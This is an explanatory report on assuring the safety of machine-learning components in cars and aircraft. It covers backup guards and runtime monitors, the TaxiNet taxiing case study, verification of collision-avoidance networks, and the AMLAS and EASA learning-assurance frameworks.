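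### Backups behind diverse perception

Because two perception systems provide only weak assurance, Bloomfield and Rushby put a backup guard behind them. They compare this design with a nuclear power station. An operational control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe envelope while it continues to operate, and a shutdown system stops it when a safety limit is crossed. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system exists largely because an emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive.

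In a car, the main AI might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. A simple backup would detect an unidentified obstruction at close range and brake hard. A second AI system focused on safety would also detect an unidentified obstruction, but much earlier, and could change lanes. If this second system makes a mistake, the backup still brakes. The assurance case therefore needs only modest confidence in the AI, enough to claim that emergency braking will be tolerably rare.

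A backup that is simple enough to be free of faults also avoids much of the problem of shared failures. Suppose the AI creates a danger once in 1,000 demands, and engineers are 99% sure the backup has no faults. The car can then fail only if the AI fails and the backup has a fault. A scene that is hard for the AI doesn't make a fault in the backup any more likely, so the chance of failure is at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000 per demand, however unreliable a faulty backup might be. This assumes that the backup's check covers the danger and that the engineers' two estimates don't share a mistake.

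The last of the eight architectures uses several simple guards as backups because one rarely suits every road. Forward radar with emergency braking may work well in dense traffic. On a motorway, a car needs to look further ahead, perhaps with cameras and conventional image processing, and slowing down may be better than braking hard. Bloomfield and Rushby call such narrow sets of conditions micro-ODDs, after the operational design domain. Engineers would define each one around a hazard that a simple guard can reliably detect and handle. A detector recognises the current conditions and selects the matching guard, which should reduce false alarms and make interventions gentler. The detector becomes critical, because selecting the motorway guard in a traffic jam could remove the protection. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task may be simple enough to do without AI, but this remains a proposal.

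### From a design to an argument

The Dstl-sponsored templates show how a guarded design becomes an assurance case. Their main example is a camera-based sensor with a learned component, monitors that check it, and conventional software that takes over when a monitor detects a problem. The templates divide the claim that this subsystem is safe into three sub-claims, one for each part, and add a side claim that explains why the three together are enough. According to the templates, this structure is unremarkable, and the difficulty lies in the reasoning behind the side claim.

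The template can be applied to the depot robot after a camera-based network has replaced its satellite receiver:

- Claim: an error in the position reading never lets the robot cross the fence.
- Sensor: in normal conditions, the network's position is within 0.5 metres of the truth at least 999 times in 1,000.
- Monitors: they detect any larger error, or conditions in which the network is unreliable, within 0.25 seconds.
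- Recovery: when a monitor raises an alarm, the device cuts power and the robot stops as it does at the 2-metre limit.
- Side claim: the robot stops in time even if the reading goes wrong just before the robot reaches the limit.

The original case had 0.4 metres to spare. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot covers that distance in 0.27 seconds, so a monitor that responds within 0.25 seconds is just fast enough. The monitor claim is harder to establish than the arithmetic in the side claim, because it requires the monitors to detect every dangerous error.

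The templates describe three kinds of monitor. One, the environment monitor, checks whether the system is in conditions that suit the network. For the robot, a light sensor could detect dusk. Subtler changes are harder to detect, and Fenn and colleagues note that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs themselves use machine learning.

A behaviour monitor checks the network's inputs and outputs against fixed limits. For example, the robot might take ten readings a second and move at most 0.15 metres between them. If each reading may be off by up to 0.5 metres, a jump of more than 1.15 metres between consecutive readings proves that at least one is out of tolerance. But an error that grows by 0.1 metres per reading passes this check every time and reaches a metre within a second.

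A health monitor checks for signs of uncertainty in the network's output. One method, attribution-based confidence, scores how much each feature of an image contributes to the output. It then alters features at random, favouring the important ones, and measures how often the output stays the same. The method works on any network, but the output for an unfamiliar image can be stable and still wrong.

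Another method trains the network to report a confidence c between 0 and 1 with each prediction P. During training, the method replaces the prediction with

cP + (1 − c)T,

where T is the correct answer, and scores the blend. Low confidence moves the blend towards the truth, which helps the network's score when P is wrong, and a penalty stops the network from reporting low confidence all the time. The templates present this as a way to detect unfamiliar conditions. The value c is not a probability, so engineers have to find a suitable alarm threshold by testing and do so again whenever the network changes.

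NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which Adelard produced for Britain's nuclear regulator, advises against relying heavily on monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs. It also warns that almost every health monitor is part of the AI or depends on its outputs, and so is about as hard to assure as the AI.

The templates also list defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. For example, the monitors may take too long, or the sensor and its monitors may depend on the same satellite signal. Authors can answer a defeater by changing the design, adding evidence or narrowing the claim, and the answer becomes part of the case. If the robot's behaviour monitor runs on the same computer as the network, a crash could disable both. Moving the monitor to a separate computer would let authors add the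 claim that no single computer failure affects both.

#### The nuclear version

The nuclear report uses three regions to define the monitors' job. In the safe region, the system causes no hazard. Engineers derive this region's limits from the safety requirements and the hazard analysis. In the effective region, the AI works properly, according to its specification and tests. The operational envelope, where the system is supposed to work, should lie inside both. If conditions drift outside the envelope but stay within both regions, the system may recover without help. The monitors should intervene when the system leaves either region.

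The safe region is usually easier to define than the effective region. A learned component can fail on isolated inputs in the middle of its effective region, so no clear boundary separates good performance from bad. A small operational envelope is easier to monitor but loses some of the benefits that justified using AI.

Monitoring is one of three ways the report allows an operator to justify an AI component. The second is to show that the component's failures are tolerable, for example because it only adjusts a plant's settings within a range where every combination is safe. The report notes that a random number generator would be just as safe there, so the operator must also show that the AI is better than a conventional alternative. The third is to argue that the AI prevents greater risks than it creates. This comparison is relevant because British law requires risks to be as low as reasonably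 practicable.

The report also explains that a full backup is often unavailable, because if conventional software could do the AI's job, the plant would use it. When a monitor raises an alarm, the system must therefore go to a safe state, such as a halt, or hand over to something else, probably a person. Guarding is easier when others can check the AI's output before it is used. For example, an AI that designs components can be wrong most of the time, as long as conventional analysis reliably picks out a good design.

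#### The aviation version

Run-time assurance is the combination of a monitor, a switch and a trusted alternative. Fenn and colleagues say there is compelling evidence that it works well in aviation, but they see obstacles to using it with AI. Aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, the strictest, to level E. If the guard has to meet level A, current practice sets three conditions: the AI function must meet at least level C, the monitors must detect all of its failures in all operating conditions, and none of those failures may disable a monitor. Separating the components can satisfy the last condition, but it is unclear whether a neural network can satisfy the other two.

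Designers can also count the benefit of a guard only once. If they have already lowered the AI's required level because the aircraft has a backup elsewhere, they cannot use the component's own monitor to justify lowering it again.

### What guards cost

A guard that acts when it shouldn't can be dangerous. If a car's guard makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, the car will brake hard for no reason about every 28 hours of driving, and a truck close behind could hit it. The Dstl-sponsored templates list both overzealous and insensitive guards as defeaters. Making a guard less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more real dangers through, so its designers have to analyse the trade-off for the whole vehicle. If they don't find an acceptable balance, they may switch the guard off, as Uber did with its emergency functions.

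Guards can also restrict the AI when it is right. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car that correctly calculates that a manoeuvre is safe but has to choose a worse one because it predicts that the first would trigger the emergency brakes. They conclude that engineers must design the layers together, while keeping them different enough that one mistake doesn't make them all fail.

Human operators are a possible alternative because they can recognise situations that no simple guard covers. The nuclear report describes human approval of all or key decisions as the most realistic arrangement for nuclear sites, but warns that it may not suit systems that must decide quickly and that a wrong output can be plausible enough to escape notice. An operator who only supervises has to stay alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong, and may then have almost no time to act. A safety case that relies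 on an operator therefore needs evidence about attention, training and reaction time, just as it would need evidence about a sensor. The NTSB found that Uber's test programme had no formal safety plan.

Fenn and colleagues point out that these designs assume a monitor is much cheaper to develop and assure than the function it monitors. This may be false for AI, because the monitor may need extra sensors and detailed knowledge of where the network performs badly.

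AI is now reducing the effort that part of this work takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This kind of proof used to take years of expert work. An assured guard is also conventional software, usually much smaller than the AI it guards, so it is a good candidate for the same kind of proof.

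The proofs show only that the programs finish without a crash or memory error. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they apply to 239 chosen starting points in the libraries, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. The makers of a braking guard would also have to specify exactly when it should brake and prove that it always does so in those cases, though no proof about its code could show that its radar detects a pedestrian.

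## A neural network that steers an aircraft on the ground

Boeing and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace built one such guarded system and developed it from requirements through to a written argument. A neural network steered a taxiing aircraft, while conventional monitors could slow or stop the aircraft. The work ran from 2018 to about 2023, and the network was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

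The project was part of Assured Autonomy, a programme of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Neema (2017) planned the programme for 2018 to 2022. Researchers were to find ways of assuring systems that contain learned components, including evidence that is valid only under certain conditions, which monitors check during operation. Neema proposed illustrative targets of cutting the number of physical trials needed by a factor of 1,000, from between 10,000 and 100,000, and holding the monitors' computing load to 10% of the system's normal use. Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, and Boeing supplied the taxiing system.

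### From a picture to a steering command

The network, called TaxiNet, receives images from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing. It has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable numbers. From each image it estimates the cross-track error, which is the nose wheel's distance from the centre line, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A conventional controller turns these two estimates into steering commands. If the aircraft is 1 metre right of the line and pointing 3 degrees to the right, the controller steers left.

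*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) reports more than 4,000 simulated 30-second runs of TaxiNet without a guard. The runs varied in time of day, weather and starting position, which could be up to 8 metres from the line. To succeed, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in ten seconds and then stay there. It succeeded in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers replayed failures with the true distance and angle in place of the network's estimates, the controller succeeded every time, so errors in those estimates had caused the failures.

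TaxiNet consistently did badly in the early morning. It also veered off where a second runway crossed the first and hid its markings. On clear afternoons its performance was erratic. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared. After they retrained the network on more varied images, with extra ones from the crossing, it succeeded in 86% of runs and left the runway in 0.5%.

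### Three monitors and three commands

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists two safety requirements that Collins gave the guarded system: keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway, and minimise unnecessary stops on the runway. The two conflict, since stopping the aircraft prevents it from leaving the runway. Neither requires the aircraft to follow the centre line closely, which is a matter of performance that Collins left to the network.

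The guard has its own estimates of the distance from the centre line, which makes it a backup guard in Bloomfield and Rushby's terms. They come from three monitors:

| Monitor | How it estimates the distance | When the guard relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Adds up the velocities from a GPS receiver | By preference |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by detecting edges and patterns | When GPS is unavailable or has the larger estimated error |
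| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When the other two are unavailable |

Adding up measurements also adds up their errors. A constant velocity error of 5 centimetres per second causes a position error of 3 metres after a minute. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared causes an error of half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The vision monitor therefore resets the satellite monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of the other two estimates. Because of these corrections, the monitors are not fully independent, and a wrong vision reading can spread to the other two.

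A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence. The contingency manager uses that monitor's estimate, a runway database and the aircraft's braking profile to predict where the aircraft would stop, then issues a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command.

In an invented example of an intervention, the aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. The runway's edge is 9 metres from the centre line. The manager orders SLOW, which means 5 metres per second, if the aircraft might come to rest more than 4 metres from the line, and HALT if it might come to rest 6 metres or more from it.

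1. A shadow misleads the network, which reports that the aircraft is on the line. It is really 3 metres to the right and moving 5 centimetres further out with every metre it travels. The controller sees no error to correct.
2. The satellite monitor puts the aircraft 2.8 metres to the right, give or take 0.9. The vision monitor puts it at 3 metres, give or take 0.4, so the selector picks vision.
3. Stopping from 10 metres per second takes 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres, during which the aircraft would move out by another 1.25 metres. In the worst case it would come to rest 3 + 0.4 + 1.25 = 4.65 metres from the line, and the manager orders SLOW.
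4. At 5 metres per second the aircraft needs only 6.25 metres to stop, and it drifts outwards half as fast as before. The predicted resting place now moves out by 0.25 metres per second and would take 5.4 seconds to reach the 6-metre limit. At full speed it would have taken 2.7.
5. If the network recovers in that time, the aircraft returns to the line. If not, the manager orders HALT and the aircraft stops at least 3 metres inside the edge.

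SLOW therefore helps meet the second requirement as well as the first. According to Cofer, it gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty, so the aircraft has to stop less often.

A fourth monitor, the confidence monitor, checks whether the current images resemble the network's training data. The guard uses it to decide when the aircraft may recover from a temporary SLOW or HALT. This is a sensible use of a monitor that is hard to assure, because the position monitors can still order another stop if it lets the aircraft recover too early.

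None of the three commands steers the aircraft. The guard can be this simple because a stopped aircraft cannot run off the pavement, although it can block a runway.

### A network that had seen only mornings

To test the guard, Collins deliberately used a badly trained network, which had seen only morning images, and ran it at 16:00. Cofer shows two demonstrations of this test, one without the guard and one in which a monitor intervenes to keep the aircraft safe. In another demonstration, a network trained only on afternoon images ran at noon, and the guard issued SLOW or HALT commands based on the predicted distance from the line.

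The slides give no figures for these tests, such as the number of runs, the largest deviation or the number of needless stops. The tests are good evidence that the parts work together, but they aren't enough to establish a failure rate for the guard, and they leave the second requirement almost untested.

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), which develops a run-time confidence measure for the same taxiing system, reports how often the network's estimate revealed that the aircraft was 2 metres or more from the line. A network trained on afternoon images detected 95% of these deviations on a clear morning at 07:30 and 85% on an overcast one. Another, whose training images included clear mornings, detected 20% at 11:45 in clear weather and 1% at 12:15 under cloud. In that last case, a guard that relied on the network's own output would have missed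 99% of the deviations, whereas the satellite and inertial monitors don't depend on light.

### From the design to the argument

Airborne software has to do what its requirements specify and nothing else. Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the requirements and then look for code that no test has exercised, since it could contain an unintended function. This check is useless for a neural network because its code is a long series of multiplications and additions, and a few tests exercise all of it. Collins accepted that the network might contain unintended functions and set out to show that none of them could affect safety.

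The template for this was ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard that sets out a reference architecture for run-time assurance, used to bound the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions". The standard was also written with a commercial aim. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the monitors and the architecture, a manufacturer should be able to change the complex function without recertifying the whole vehicle. For a learned component, this could mean retraining the network without repeating the full certification.

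Collins described the design in AADL, a language for modelling system architectures, and attached a contract to each component. A contract states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Simplified contracts for the taxiing aircraft might read:

- Selected monitor: if the sensor errors stay within their limits, the estimate is within its stated error of the true distance.
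- Contingency manager: if the estimate is that good, HALT comes before the predicted resting place passes the limit.
- Brakes: after HALT, the aircraft stops within the distance in the braking profile.
- Network: no guarantee.

A tool called AGREE then checks that each component's assumptions follow from the other components' guarantees and the design's assumptions about the outside world, and that all the guarantees together imply the requirement for the whole system. If the proof succeeds with no guarantee from the network, the safety claim doesn't depend on the network. AGREE checks only whether the contracts fit together, so engineers still need tests to find out whether the vision monitor stays within its stated error on a wet runway.

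A mistake in the selector or the contingency manager could disable all the monitors at once. The team therefore wrote formal specifications for these two programs and used tools to generate the programs, along with proofs that they meet the specifications. This rules out coding errors but not errors in the specifications, such as a HALT limit too close to the edge.

Finally, a tool called Resolute generated the assurance argument from the AADL model. The argument rests on the run-time assurance architecture and is supported by three claims: the monitors are diverse and the selector chooses among them; the selector and manager are correct, as shown by the proofs; and the aircraft seldom stops needlessly while a monitor is available. Generating the argument from the model is useful when the design changes. If an engineer deletes the vision monitor from the model, a rule that requires diverse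 monitors fails the next time Resolute runs, whereas a hand-drawn diagram would not change. The quality of the argument still depends on the people who write the rules.

### Collision avoidance in flight

The programme's second problem was to keep an aircraft well clear of another in the air. The aircraft could not halt in flight, so it needed a different kind of backup. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes how Boeing trained a network by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes in simulation and penalises bad ones. Training took 100 million steps, or about three years of simulated flight. The software runs the trained network repeatedly in a simple simulator to produce a route of 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, in less than 60 milliseconds.

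In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the aircraft avoided the conflict and returned to its route 98% of the time. Most of the failures began with the two aircraft already too close together. The simulations assumed a single intruder that never changed its plans and whose position was known exactly. Osipychev and colleagues concluded that the network needed a safety layer on top. They demonstrated the system in 2021 with a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, at Grant County International Airport in Washington State.

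*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) shows the guard that Collins added. When an alert arrives, the neural planner and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. The guard predicts the intruder's path and the aircraft's own path along each route, assesses whether the two stay far enough apart, and selects a plan. Checking this network is easier than checking the one on the runway because it produces a complete plan that the guard can examine before the aircraft follows it. The demonstrations included a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network, but again no failure rates were published.

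Engineers from Collins and Boeing also analysed a collision-avoidance network that had flown in a controlled test with two aircraft. They used Marabou, a program that either proves that no input in a given range makes a network break a rule or finds one that does. The network had only two hidden layers of 64 units each and about 4,800 adjustable parameters, compared with TaxiNet's two million.

Marabou handles only linear conditions, so the engineers had to express "keep your distance" as a linear condition. They considered two aircraft flying at the same speed, exactly at the minimum separation of 2,000 metres, with the intruder on the right. Let ψ be the intruder's heading minus the aircraft's own, and let τ be the angle through which the aircraft turns right in the next second. The distance then shrinks if τ > ψ. The aircraft can turn at most 3 degrees in a second, so the network's choice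 affects whether the distance grows or shrinks only when ψ lies between −3 and 3 degrees.

For every direction to the intruder that the engineers sampled, Marabou found a case in which the network let the distance shrink when it could have prevented this. The network did not behave as the engineers expected in five of six typical encounters. In another test, a change of 0.02 in its scaled inputs changed the output from a hard left turn to a right turn. However, it reliably turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away.

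The distance started to shrink at 2 kilometres, which is still short of a collision, and the guard was there for such cases. But the behaviour had not appeared in either the simulations or the flight. The engineers thought it probably occurred because the aircraft had seldom reached the boundary in training, so the network had few examples to learn from there.

### Whether a monitor is easier to verify than the network

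In 2020 Cofer suggested that monitors and backups may be no easier to verify than the network, and Fenn and colleagues later raised the same doubt.

In the taxiing system, the doubt applies to some parts more than to others. The satellite monitor does a little arithmetic on a well-understood signal. The vision monitor is conventional code that engineers can trace and review, but reviewing it doesn't reveal how large its errors can be in glare or at a crossing where the line disappears. Its advantage over the network is that it only has to keep the aircraft on the pavement, not close to the line, and can hand over to another monitor when it can't detect the line. The confidence monitor has to determine whether an image is unfamiliar, which may be as hard as interpreting it.

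Some later work tries to derive the monitor from the parts of the system that engineers understand. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the taxiing network and models only the controller and the aircraft's motion. From these it computes the weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition on the network's outputs that still guarantees safety. Any network that satisfies this condition is safe in that system, however it works inside. The resulting conditions were small enough for people to understand, even though the network has many possible outputs.

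The ideal condition compares the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position, which the aircraft doesn't know. A monitor can use a version that refers only to the estimates, since these determine the steering commands and a model of the aircraft predicts where the commands lead. This version is stricter and may reject harmless outputs. Its guarantee also depends on how accurate the model is.

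In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) measure the network's errors instead. For each true position, they use labelled images to calculate a range for the probability of each possible reading. During operation, their guard tracks every set of beliefs about the position that fits these ranges and the readings so far, and permits an action only if it is safe with at least a chosen probability under all of them. The guarantee holds if the true error rates lie within the ranges. Ranges calculated from morning images may not contain the afternoon's error rates, so the problem of the morning-trained network remains. The version with the full guarantee is also too slow for the largest models they tried.

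Guards are easiest to build when the correct answers are already stored. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, looks up its decisions in tables that are too large for current avionics, so engineers have trained networks to compress them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) examines Safety Nets, which add a small table of the inputs that the network is known to get wrong. This makes even a poor network safe, though a poor network needs a larger table. The method does not suit a network that steers using pictures of a runway, because nobody can list the correct answer for every possible picture.

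By 2023 Cofer had concluded that aviation should begin with networks whose failure would have minor consequences, or with small networks that take a few well-defined numbers as input, where engineers may be able to rule out unintended behaviour. Neural networks are best at perception, which is also the hardest task to verify.

### After the programme

Boeing continued with automated taxiing and signed a partnership contract with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to try out future rules for machine learning on board aircraft. According to Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, the work with EASA is meant to establish what regulators should require of safety-related AI. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that EASA's guidance on machine learning uses the experimental taxi system as an example. In 2025 Boeing tested a Caravan at NASA's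 Ames Research Center in California. Engineers in a trailer transcribed the controllers' taxi instructions and sent them to the aircraft, where the crew accepted and confirmed them (Boeing, 2025). Pilots would monitor such a system constantly, as they do an autopilot.

Airbus has been working on the same problem. Its Optimate project ended in October 2026 after three years and 500 hours of tests on the tarmac (Comoglio, 2026, *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*). DARPA moved on to a programme called ANSR, which combines learning with symbolic reasoning in the hope of making systems easier to assure.

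The rules are still unfinished. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reports that EASA is moving towards requirements for particular domains of aviation. In *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a 2026 conference talk from Collins, Kirov describes the industry's certification standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, as in development.

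## Arguing that a learned component meets its requirements

Collins needed no guarantee about the taxiing network because the guard could locate the aircraft with other sensors and stop it before it left the pavement. A car approaching a busy crossing has no simple sensor for locating pedestrians. If the car's assurance case relies on a neural network to find them, even with modest reliability, it needs an argument about the network itself. The car's makers have to show that they specified the right behaviour, that the data represented the operating domain, and that the trained network meets that specification, including when it runs on the car's own computer.

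Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), from the University of York, is a widely used template for this argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines a six-stage process with a GSN argument pattern for each stage. It is mainly for offline supervised learning, in which engineers train a network on labelled examples and freeze it before use.

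### AMLAS stage by stage

| Stage | Input | Output | Claim | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements allocated to the component | The component meets its allocated requirements in the stated environment | Hazard analysis and system architecture, plus the results of all later stages |
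| 2. Safety requirements | Allocated requirements | Measurable requirements for the model | The measurable requirements preserve the intent of the allocated ones | Expert review, simulation |
| 3. Data | Measurable requirements | Data requirements and three datasets | The data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model | Checks of the datasets, a log of how the team produced them |
| 4. Training | Measurable requirements, development data, internal test data | A selected model | The team developed the model in a suitable way | Development log, internal test results |
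| 5. Verification | Measurable requirements, selected model, verification data | Verification results | The model meets each requirement on data its developers have not seen | Independent tests, sometimes mathematical proofs |
| 6. Deployment | Verified model, system safety requirements, description of the environment | Integrated component and test results | The component still meets its requirements inside the system | Tests on the target hardware in realistic scenarios |

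In the scoping stage, engineers decide how much the network has to achieve. Conventional backups and human supervisors can reduce what is required of it, so the depot robot's steering network would get no requirement about the fence. The scoping pattern also explicitly assumes that the allocated requirements are correct. Only the safety case for the whole vehicle can support that assumption. If the vehicle's engineers set the wrong requirements, showing that the network meets them does not show that it is safe.

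Measurable requirements must cover performance and robustness, and must concern outputs that affect safety. An average error rate is a poor measure because some errors are more dangerous than others. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a 40 mph sign, where misreading it as 70 is much more dangerous than misreading it as 30.

Data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. A DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure had unbalanced training data, with 93.6% coming from male patients. Accuracy depends on the people who label the data. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three specialists labelled retinal images, first by majority vote and then by adjudicating their disagreements. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the adjudicated labels than with the majority-vote labels.

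The team divides its data into development data for building models, internal test data for comparing them, and verification data for trying to make the chosen model fail. The developers must not see the verification data, because if they knew which images would appear in the test, they could train a model that passed on those images but failed on similar ones. The people who collect verification data look for difficult but realistic cases, such as an icy road on a foggy, rainy day with an oncoming vehicle on the wrong side. When a model fails verification, the team may have to return to an earlier stage. If developers then study the images it failed on, those images are no longer unseen, and the next round needs new ones.

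Direct support for the model's safety comes from verification, where every performance and robustness requirement gets its own claim and evidence. The data checks give indirect support, as does the team's record of why it chose one model from the several candidates it usually produces during training. In the GSN pattern, the checks and the record attach to the main argument at "assurance claim points", where a reader needs extra grounds for confidence.

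Engineers cannot check some requirements before deployment. A detector that finds every pedestrian in half a second on a workstation may take two seconds on a car's computer, so they have to test timing on the final hardware.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for automatic emergency braking. The full process yields 34 items of safety evidence for this one component.

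### Pedestrians at a crossing

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the method with a pedestrian detector, using requirements from an earlier paper by Gauerhof and colleagues. With data requirements added from their other driving examples, the chain runs as follows:

- Vehicle: when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify people on or close to it in their correct positions.
- Detector output: the detector draws a box around each person. The box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.
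- Performance: the detector must locate a specified feature within 5 pixels of its true position in every frame, and identify the presence of any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
- Robustness: it must do this in all the lighting the car will meet, whatever the person's pose.
- Data: the images must come from a camera position like the car's own. They must cover all times of day and include sunlight, cloud, street lighting and rural roads lit by headlights. Labels must follow a fixed rule, such as marking a pedestrian's position at the point nearest the roadway.

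Each number needs a justification. Suppose the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of one second. From 50 kilometres per hour it stops in about 30 metres, so detection at 50 metres is early enough. From 80 kilometres per hour it needs 63 metres, so detection at 50 metres is too late. The vehicle requirement therefore depends on an unstated assumption about speed, which the assurance case should include.

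The 5-pixel limit is harder to interpret. Suppose the camera's images are 1,920 pixels wide and span 60 degrees, and the camera sits 1.4 metres above a flat road. At a distance of 50 metres, one pixel covers about 3 centimetres, so a sideways error of 5 pixels is only 15 centimetres. But if the software judges distance by how far below the horizon a person's feet appear, which is about 47 pixels at 50 metres, a 5-pixel error can change the estimate to as little as 45 metres or as much as 56. The detector can therefore meet its requirement while the software places somebody who is on the crossing several metres beyond it.

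The accuracy figure is ambiguous too. If it means the share of frames that the detector classifies correctly, and people appear in 5% of frames, a detector that never reports anybody scores 0.95 and passes. If it means the share of people detected in each frame, the detector may miss 7 in 100, and the requirement doesn't specify whether it may miss the same people repeatedly. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car takes 1.4 seconds to travel from the 50-metre mark to the last point at which it can still stop. At ten frames a second, the detector processes 14 frames in that time. If misses were independent, the chance of missing a person in all 14 would be 0.07^14, or practically zero. If the detector misses the same people in every frame, perhaps those in dark coats at night, the car fails to brake in time for 7% of pedestrians.

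Translating a safe crossing into numbers is the weakest step. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what engineers can specify a "semantic gap", and say that even a credible set of requirements for an open environment is very hard to write, let alone a complete one. The main ways to check the translation are expert review and simulation. All later tests compare the network with the numbers, so they can't reveal that the numbers are wrong.

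The data also cover the operating domain poorly. For a detector of road signs, Hawkins and colleagues count 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for every combination would take about 50 million images without an error. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical datasets will be incomplete and ask developers to explain why the gaps are tolerable. Their example is JAAD, a public collection of road-crossing videos with thorough labels and a wide range of poses but few types of crossing. A developer would have to justify using it elsewhere.

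Arguing that a car is safe is harder when people can give it instructions. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) consider cars controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions in ordinary language into driving. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse while somebody is behind it. Yu and colleagues argue that existing methods for driving systems don't address this hazard. They propose one argument pattern for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones, both divided by situation, such as overtaking or reversing. The rejection pattern isn't enough by itself, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy it but be useless. So far they have built one safety case with these patterns, for SimLingo, a model that drives in a simulator.

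### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators face the same problem with stricter targets and an existing body of software rules. EASA's answer is learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, describes this as planned, systematic steps to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, with sufficient generalisation and robustness.

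The draft industry standard ED-324/ARP6983, from the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE, builds on the same concept. Engineers traditionally picture aircraft development as a V, with requirements and design descending on the left and integration and testing rising on the right. The draft adds a second V to make a W. In the first V, engineers specify, train and verify the model. In the second, they implement it in the aircraft's software and hardware and check that it still performs as it did before. They must check this on the integrated system because testing the individual software and hardware items cannot show that the installed model matches the trained one.

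#### What replaces coverage and traceability

Code coverage was no help with the taxiing network because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test case can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network's code. A conventional program might handle strong crosswinds in separate lines of code, which a coverage report would list as unexecuted if no test included such a wind. A network stores its response to crosswinds in the same numbers as everything else it has learned, so a coverage report would not reveal the missing test.

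Using a finer measure doesn't make the method work. Many networks are built from units that output zero whenever their input is negative. A network with 128 of these units can have up to 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) patterns of active and inactive units, which is too many for any test programme to cover, and the network may respond differently in each one.

Tracing requirements to code also fails because no individual number in the network corresponds to "follow the line in a crosswind". EASA wants developers to trace the learning process instead, from collecting and preparing the data, through each training run, to the exact model they deliver. If an aircraft drifts off the line in fog, an investigator can then find out how many foggy images the developers used and how they labelled them, though not which numbers in the network caused the error. Developers also check how well the data cover the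 operating domain and measure performance on independent data.

#### Generalisation, stability and robustness

Generalisation is a model's ability to perform well on inputs from its operating domain that it did not meet in training. EASA's guidance calls for a numerical bound on how much worse the model could be in operation. If developers test a finished model on n independent, representative inputs, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − η,

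|test error − true error| ≤ √(ln(2/η) / 2n).

With 10,000 test images and 95% confidence, the two error rates differ by at most 1.4 percentage points.

A bound based on the training data is weaker because training selects the model that fits those data well. If training could have produced any of N models, the bound becomes

|training error − true error| ≤ √((ln N + ln(2/η)) / 2n).

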